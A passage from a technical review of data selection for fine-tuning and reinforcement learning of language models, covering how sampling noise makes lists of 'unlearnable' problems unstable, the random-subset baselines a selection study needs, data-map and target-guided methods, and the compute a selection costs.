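A low pass rate can rise as the model improves. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) reported that the model hardly improves on some hard problems during training, even though it occasionally solves them, and called these problems unlearnable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined this claim by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 maths problems with five random seeds and eight solutions per problem.

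The average reward on the problems did rise, by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 for problems classed as learnable and 0.380 for easy ones. This is slow, about a third of the learnable rate, but clearly above zero.

The list of unlearnable problems was much less reliable than the effect. Chakma and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to every problem from one fixed model and found 292 problems with a pass rate of at most 10%. An unlearnable problem must also have produced some reward during training, because otherwise it might simply be impossible for the model. The number of problems that qualify depends on how one applies this condition across the seeds:

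| Rule for keeping one of the 292 hard problems | Problems labelled unlearnable |
|---|---|
| Some reward in every one of the five runs (published rule) | 74 |
| Some reward in a single run | 145 to 150, depending on the seed |
| At least one success in the 128 later samples | 181 |
| Some reward in at least one of the five runs | 228 |

(One passage of the paper describes the 181 as problems with no success in 128 samples, but its other counts only fit the opposite reading.)

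Simple probability explains the spread. If a problem has an even chance of producing a reward in one run, it has a 3% chance of doing so in all five runs and a 97% chance of doing so in at least one. Each seed added to the published rule therefore shrinks the list further instead of averaging out the noise. Of the 218 problems that the rule excluded for lack of reward, the fixed model later solved 116 at least once.

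Even 128 samples can miss a problem that the model is able to solve. With a true pass rate of 1%, each sample fails with probability 0.99, so the chance of no success is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28.

| True pass rate | No success in 8 samples | No success in 32 | No success in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| 2% | 85% | 52% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% | Almost never |

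A problem with a 1% pass rate needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Problems near the cut-off cause similar trouble. When Chakma and colleagues evaluated the same model twice with 32 samples per problem, the two lists of hard problems had an overlap of 0.80 (the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either). Lists from models trained with different seeds had an overlap of 0.75, so most of the apparent difference between seeds was sampling noise. They estimate that an overlap of 0.80 needs about 40 samples per problem, 0.90 needs 242 and 0.95 needs 2,111. With eight samples, the expected overlap is 0.63. These numbers depend on the model and on how many problems lie near the cut-off. Pooling the samples also helps. One estimate from 128 samples gave an overlap of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a rule that required four separate 32-sample estimates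 to agree.

It remains unclear why the unlearnable problems improve slowly. They produced a usable update in 2.1 steps per run on average, compared with 3.1 for learnable problems, but about a fifth of them had at least as many usable updates as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. Chen and colleagues had pointed to the gradients, which were less similar to one another for unlearnable problems than for easy ones. Part of that difference arose because hard problems yield fewer correct solutions from which to estimate a gradient. With equal numbers of correct solutions, the ratio of gradient similarity in easy problems to that in unlearnable ones fell from 2.3 to 1.5, although this comparison kept only the less extreme problems.

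An unreliable list may do little damage in training. Chakma and colleagues removed two versions of the list, one with over five times as much of the usable training signal as the other. Accuracy on held-out problems differed by less than one point, but the experiment was too small to detect differences of that size. The model was also very small, and a stronger one could improve on hard problems at quite a different rate.

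### Hard labels and hard problems

A labelled example is hard when the model gives its recorded answer a low probability, which one pass through the model computes exactly for a given checkpoint. A reinforcement learning problem is hard when the model rarely produces a correct answer. Its pass rate can only be estimated from samples, so 0 correct out of 8 is much weaker evidence of difficulty than a label probability of 0.01.

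Hard labelled examples and hard reinforcement learning problems have almost opposite effects on training. A labelled example with a probability of 0.01 pushes the model towards its label with a strength of 0.99, close to the maximum. A problem with a pass rate of 1% gives no update in 92% of groups of eight attempts. Preference pairs behave like labelled examples, because DPO's gradient grows as the model's implicit reward shifts towards the rejected response. Mislabelled hard examples and pairs can therefore do harm, while hard problems mostly waste computation. Setting these problems aside and testing them again later in training makes more sense than deleting them, since a better model may solve them often enough to learn from them.

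Wrong recorded answers also differ in how much they harm training, and they do the most damage when the model can find them and learn to repeat them. Wang and colleagues trained a model on their top-ranked problem alone and varied its recorded answer. With the correct answer, 12.7, accuracy on MATH500 reached 73.4%. With an arbitrary large number that the model never produced, accuracy reached 64.4%, about the same as with no reward at all. With the wrong answer 4, which the model did sometimes produce, accuracy reached 57.0%.

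The recorded answer to that problem was 12.8, which is slightly wrong, though the error did no measurable harm. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of samples and 12.8 in only 6%, so the pass rate alone would have made the problem look hard. The error may even explain the problem's top rank, since the model had to change its usual answer to earn the reward. Such cases are easy to find if the sampled answers are saved along with their rewards. As with factual questions, a consistent answer that differs from the recorded one is a reason to check the dataset.

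## Testing whether the selection helped

A model trained on a selected subset may beat one trained on all the data even if the selection rule is useless, because a random subset may beat the full dataset too. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared training on 10,000 random examples with training on the full dataset for each of three instruction datasets of 52,000 to 100,000 examples, averaging over five seeds. With the random subset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.7 to 2.7 points higher and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct scored 1.1 to 1.6 points lower. Beating the full dataset is therefore weak evidence for the selection rule unless a random subset of the same size fails to do so.

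### A test to run

Before computing any scores, set aside some examples from the dataset and check their labels by hand. Find a second test set that someone collected independently. Then evaluate five models on both:

1. the model before fine-tuning
2. a model trained on all the data
3. a model trained on a random subset, redrawn for each seed
4. a model trained on the selected subset
5. a model trained on a subset of the same size chosen by the loss at a single checkpoint

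Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, note that studies often omit a comparison with the model before fine-tuning, which can change the conclusion. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on subsets of four instruction datasets. Their selection method averaged 56.1% on MMLU, slightly more than random selection, but the model had scored 56.2% before fine-tuning. On TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, scores rose from 42.0% to 60.9%. A test is of little use for comparing training sets if fine-tuning can't improve the model's score on it.

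The single-checkpoint subset shows whether recording the whole run was worthwhile. It should follow the same rule as the selection, but use only the checkpoint at the end of the first epoch. If the selection keeps low-confidence examples, the subset should contain the examples with the highest loss at that checkpoint. If the selection keeps high-variability examples, the subset should contain those with probabilities closest to 0.5.

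Several seeds are necessary because scores vary a lot between random subsets. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B on five random draws of 10,000 examples from the same pool, and the model's average test score ranged from 51.6% to 54.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. With that much variation, three runs per subset can only establish gains of about two points or more. Detecting a true one-point gain 80% of the time would take about 13 runs per subset.

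Testing whether the method works, and not just whether one subset is good, also requires repeating the scoring run with new seeds. Every model should get the same amount of tuning, and none of that tuning should use the independent test set.

With five seeds and subsets that each contain a third of the data, this test takes as much computation as ten full training runs, plus the scoring. That is hard to justify for one small fine-tuning job, but makes more sense when many later models will be trained on the subset.

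### Equal epochs or equal steps

Suppose a dataset has 30,000 examples. Training for three epochs in batches of 100 takes 900 steps on the full dataset and 300 steps on a third of it. Comparing the two models after the same number of epochs shows whether the subset can save training time without losing accuracy.

When both runs use the same number of training steps, the model trains on each selected example nine times instead of three. This comparison shows whether the model learns more from the selected examples for the same amount of training. Training takes just as long, and the extra repetition gives the model more opportunity to memorise errors. The main S2L comparison used equal steps.

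If training on the subset gives better results at equal epochs, the reason may be that shorter training was better. Training on all 30,000 examples for one epoch, with the learning-rate schedule shortened to end at step 300, would test this. It is also the obvious alternative to selection when there is only enough compute for 300 steps.

A random subset and a selected subset of the same size take the same number of steps either way, so the choice matters less when comparing them. But if the selected responses are twice as long as the random ones, each step takes about twice the computation, so it is worth reporting the number of training tokens too.

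### Random selection from large pools

Xia and colleagues tested six selection methods on OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million instructions with responses, and on about 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat. Each method chose 10,000 examples, and the models trained on them for three epochs. The scores below are averages over six measures of reasoning, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

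| Model and pool | Five random draws | Lowest of six methods | Highest of six methods | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.5–59.6% | 53.8% | 60.5% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0% | 47.6% | 53.5% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, WildChat | 52.8–54.4% | 51.2% | 54.6% | 54.6% |

Of the 24 combinations of method, model and pool, five beat the best of five random draws and ten did worse than the worst one. A method that was no different from random selection would have a one in six chance of each outcome, or about four cases of each in 24. The number of successes is therefore close to what chance would produce, but the number of failures is higher.

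The significance tests in the paper are weaker evidence. All the p-values are above 0.05, but the tests appear to pool scores from different benchmarks. Since those scores range from about 30% to 80%, a consistent two-point gain would be hard to detect. None of the six methods tested was a data map, and the test of LESS was unfair. LESS favours examples whose gradients resemble those of examples from a target task, but the study used a random sample of the pool as the target.

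Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used up to 5.8 million examples gathered for the open Tülu 2 models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for two epochs and averaged the scores from seven tests. They trained a separate model for each test when using the smaller subsets, but one model for all seven when using the subset of 326,000 examples.

| Selection | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
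|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss before fine-tuning | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling loss before fine-tuning | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Selecting by loss or IFD was worse than random selection at every size. Random selection scored three points higher in the last column when it drew equally from every source, so a method could beat an ordinary random sample merely by balancing the sources. Tests on a pool with several sources therefore need both an ordinary random baseline and a source-balanced one.

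RDS+ was the clear exception. It represents each example by a weighted average of the model's hidden states and compares it with a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the target tasks. It cycles through the target examples, selecting the most similar training example for each. With Llama-3.1-8B and 939,000 examples, its lead over balanced random selection shrank to 1.4 points (76.1 against 74.7). The random figures are means of three runs, but the RDS+ figures are from single runs.

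RDS+ lost its lead over random selection on another model. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) selected 70,000 examples from two million for the 16-billion-parameter Ling-mini-2.0 and averaged five runs. RDS+ and random selection both scored 82.6%, and the full pool scored 83.3%. The paper's own version, which removes redundancy from the representations before comparing them, scored 84.0%. However, as described, it retrieves training examples similar to the test inputs themselves, so some of that gain may not carry over to new questions.

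The gains from selecting by length also failed to transfer between models. Xia and colleagues grouped similar examples and selected within each group by token length, favouring longer texts. Llama-3-8B gained two to three points over the average random draw, but Qwen2-7B gained nothing. When Shu and colleagues selected by length for Ling-mini-2.0, the average fell to 74.2%.

### Data-map scores against random selection

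In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) ran the newest and most direct test of selection by training dynamics. They computed confidence and variability from length-normalised response probabilities, as Hidden Cartographer does, and kept the examples with the lowest confidence or the highest variability. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, keeping between 1% and 75% of the data. High variability was among the best rules for both models on one dataset, Social IQa, but random selection was competitive everywhere and often the best.

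They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied mixture. HumanEval tests whether a model can write working Python functions.

| Selection | BBH, 1% kept | BBH, 25% kept | HumanEval, 1% kept | HumanEval, 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 45.2% | 48.0% | 15.7% | 29.5% |
| Highest variability | 7.5% | 47.9% | 14.9% | 30.6% |
| Highest perplexity | 11.5% | 48.3% | 6.5% | 31.4% |
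| Random | 47.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| One example per cluster | 48.6% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 40.2% |

Training on all the data gave 48.5% on BBH and 45.9% on HumanEval. The HumanEval scores are noisy, since the score for random selection fell from 36.5% to 31.1% when the subset grew from 5% to 10% of the data. Still, both data-map rules scored below random selection at four of the five sizes tested. With 25% of the data, they also did no better than perplexity, even though they require a full scoring run and perplexity takes only one pass through the untrained model.

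Pandia and colleagues blame poor coverage, as Zheng and colleagues did for images. They clustered the examples by hidden state and measured how much each subset's cluster shares differed from the full dataset's. Random subsets always differed least. On the multiple-choice datasets, the rank correlation between this difference and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. But the calculation combines subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets tend to resemble the full data more and also produce better models, so some negative correlation would appear even if coverage itself had no effect.

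A selection rule based on coverage provides better evidence. It groups the data into as many clusters as the subset has examples, then picks one example at random from each. On the multiple-choice data, it roughly matched random selection, which already covers a uniform dataset well. On Tülu 3, it usually did better than random selection. Picking the example with the highest perplexity in each cluster, instead of a random one, did not improve results.

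### Small budgets and specialised tasks

Researchers who do find gains usually select less data or train for narrower tasks. Hidden Cartographer beat random selection in medicine, law and finance when it kept 10% to 15% of the pool. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. That held for competing selection methods too, so the smaller dataset or shorter training may explain part of the gain. The best method also depended on the test. IFD beat a method called DEITA on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on BBH.

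There is a simple reason for a targeted method to do well at small budgets. Suppose 4,000 of 200,000 examples are relevant to the task:

| Examples kept | Relevant ones in a random subset | Most that a perfect selector could include |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Nayak and colleagues found that the selector's advantage fell from fiftyfold to twofold when they chose 500 to 10,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, using three seeds and five target tasks. Random selection often did worse at small budgets but caught up at larger ones. Changing the pool also changed the ranking of the methods, and in some settings even the strongest methods didn't improve on the untrained model.

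This argument does little to support selecting data by a difficulty score. Low confidence doesn't show that an example is relevant, and if every example in the dataset is relevant, there are no irrelevant ones to remove.

### Counting the cost

Let one training run on all the data cost 1. If scoring costs *c* and the subset is a fraction *s* of the data, then scoring once and training *k* models on the subset costs *c* + *ks*, compared with *k* for training them all on everything. Selection saves computation when

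*k* > *c* / (1 − *s*).

With a subset of one third, trained for the same number of epochs:

| How the scores are obtained | Scoring cost | Total for one model | Saves computation from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full run, logged during training | 1 | 1.33 | the 2nd model |
| One full run with separate evaluation passes | 1.33 | 1.67 | the 3rd model |
| Three full runs | 3 | 3.33 | the 5th model |
| A proxy that costs a tenth as much | 0.1 | 0.43 | the 1st model |

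The second model has to be one that the old scores still apply to, such as the same base model trained with different settings. A new base model may need new scores.

Choosing a random third of the data requires no scoring, so selection never saves computation by comparison. To justify the extra computation, selection has to produce a better model than a larger random subset would. If three models share one scoring run, each could instead train on a random two thirds of the data with the same computation. If ten share it, each could train on a random 43%.

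Scoring a large pool even once takes a lot of compute. Scoring 5.8 million examples takes about as much as training for two epochs on a million of them, if their lengths are similar. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was worth this extra compute only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, trained over 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted the compute used for selection when comparing methods. Methods based on perplexity or gradients were almost never the best use of a fixed compute budget, although they could be worthwhile when the same model was trained repeatedly for different tasks. Methods that needed little compute, such as matching words, did better. Perplexity selection was worthwhile only if the trained model was about five times larger than the scoring model, and gradient selection only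 if it was about ten times larger.

### Selecting with a trusted target set

Training dynamics describe how a model learns everything in the pool, including the pool's errors and irrelevant material. If a team has a small set of trusted examples of what the model should do, it can measure how similar each training example is to them.

*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2025) computes each response's loss twice, once normally and once with three similar trusted examples in the prompt. The score is the drop in loss, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.4 gives a score of 0.6. This resembles the excess loss in *Rho-1*, but the prompt replaces the separately trained reference model. Responses with higher scores get more weight in training.

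In supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o judged responses from models trained with the method closer to the reference answers than responses from ordinarily trained models in 71% to 85% of comparisons. The method performed about as well as one that trains a reference model, but added 1.5% to the training time instead of 10%. Keeping only the top-scoring examples worked less well than weighting examples. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting.

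TACS, a method from Yang and colleagues, trains briefly on the trusted examples alone, then scores each example in the pool by the relative fall in its loss between the first and last checkpoints of that run. A fall from 2.0 to 1.5 gives a score of 0.25. The model does not train on the pool before scoring it, so it cannot memorise the pool's wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, TACS lost less accuracy than gradient-based methods that had first trained on the noisy images.

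For language models, the benefit depended on the task. On TyDiQA, TACS averaged 60.9%, compared with 48.1% for random selection and 52.0% for the full datasets. On MMLU and BBH, TACS was within half a point of random selection, and the untrained model did slightly better than both. Scoring four datasets for three tasks took TACS 58 GPU-hours, compared with 187 for LESS. LESS can reuse its gradients for new tasks, so by the published figures it would need less compute than TACS with one dataset and seven or more tasks.

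Target-guided selection is the better choice when the pool is broad, the task is narrow and the trusted examples resemble what users will ask. Training dynamics suit a team that has no such examples or wants to audit the labels of a single dataset. A poor target can give worse results than no target. When Ivison and colleagues used chat prompts from Arena Hard as the target for Llama-3.1-8B, the model scored 84.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 72.4 under balanced random selection, but its average over seven tests was 67.3, compared with 74.7.

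The trusted examples must also be separate from the test questions. A further control is to add them to the random subset, because otherwise only the selection method benefits from this good data.

### Signs that a selection has failed

Any report of a selection experiment should include the class counts, sources, lengths and individual test results, because a higher average score can hide most of these failures.

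| Failure | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Minority classes are lost | Small classes shrink more than large ones, and their accuracy falls while the average holds steady | Report accuracy by class, and select within classes |
| One source or length dominates | The subset's source shares or lengths differ from the pool's. The instructions IFD chose from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens | Compare with a random subset matched for source and length |
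| The ranking changes with the seed or the scoring data | Repeated scoring selects different examples. When Yang and colleagues changed only the data LESS first trained on, its top 500 overlapped by as little as 7% | Average several scoring runs, and report the overlap |
| The gain vanishes on a second model | RDS+ beat random selection on Llama-2-7B but not on Ling-mini-2.0 | Repeat the test on the model that will use the data |
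| One test improves at the expense of others | With 326,000 examples, IFD beat balanced random selection on AlpacaEval (57.4 against 43.2) but collapsed on SQuAD (17.0 against 87.9) | Report every test, including skills the selection did not target |
| The subset is too small or too hard | Scores fall far below those of a random subset, as with high variability at 1% of Tülu 3 | Keep more data, or add typical examples |
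| Less training explains the gain | A random subset beats the full dataset too | Shorten training on the full dataset |
| The selection fits the test | The gain disappears on newly collected questions | Keep test inputs out of scoring and tuning |
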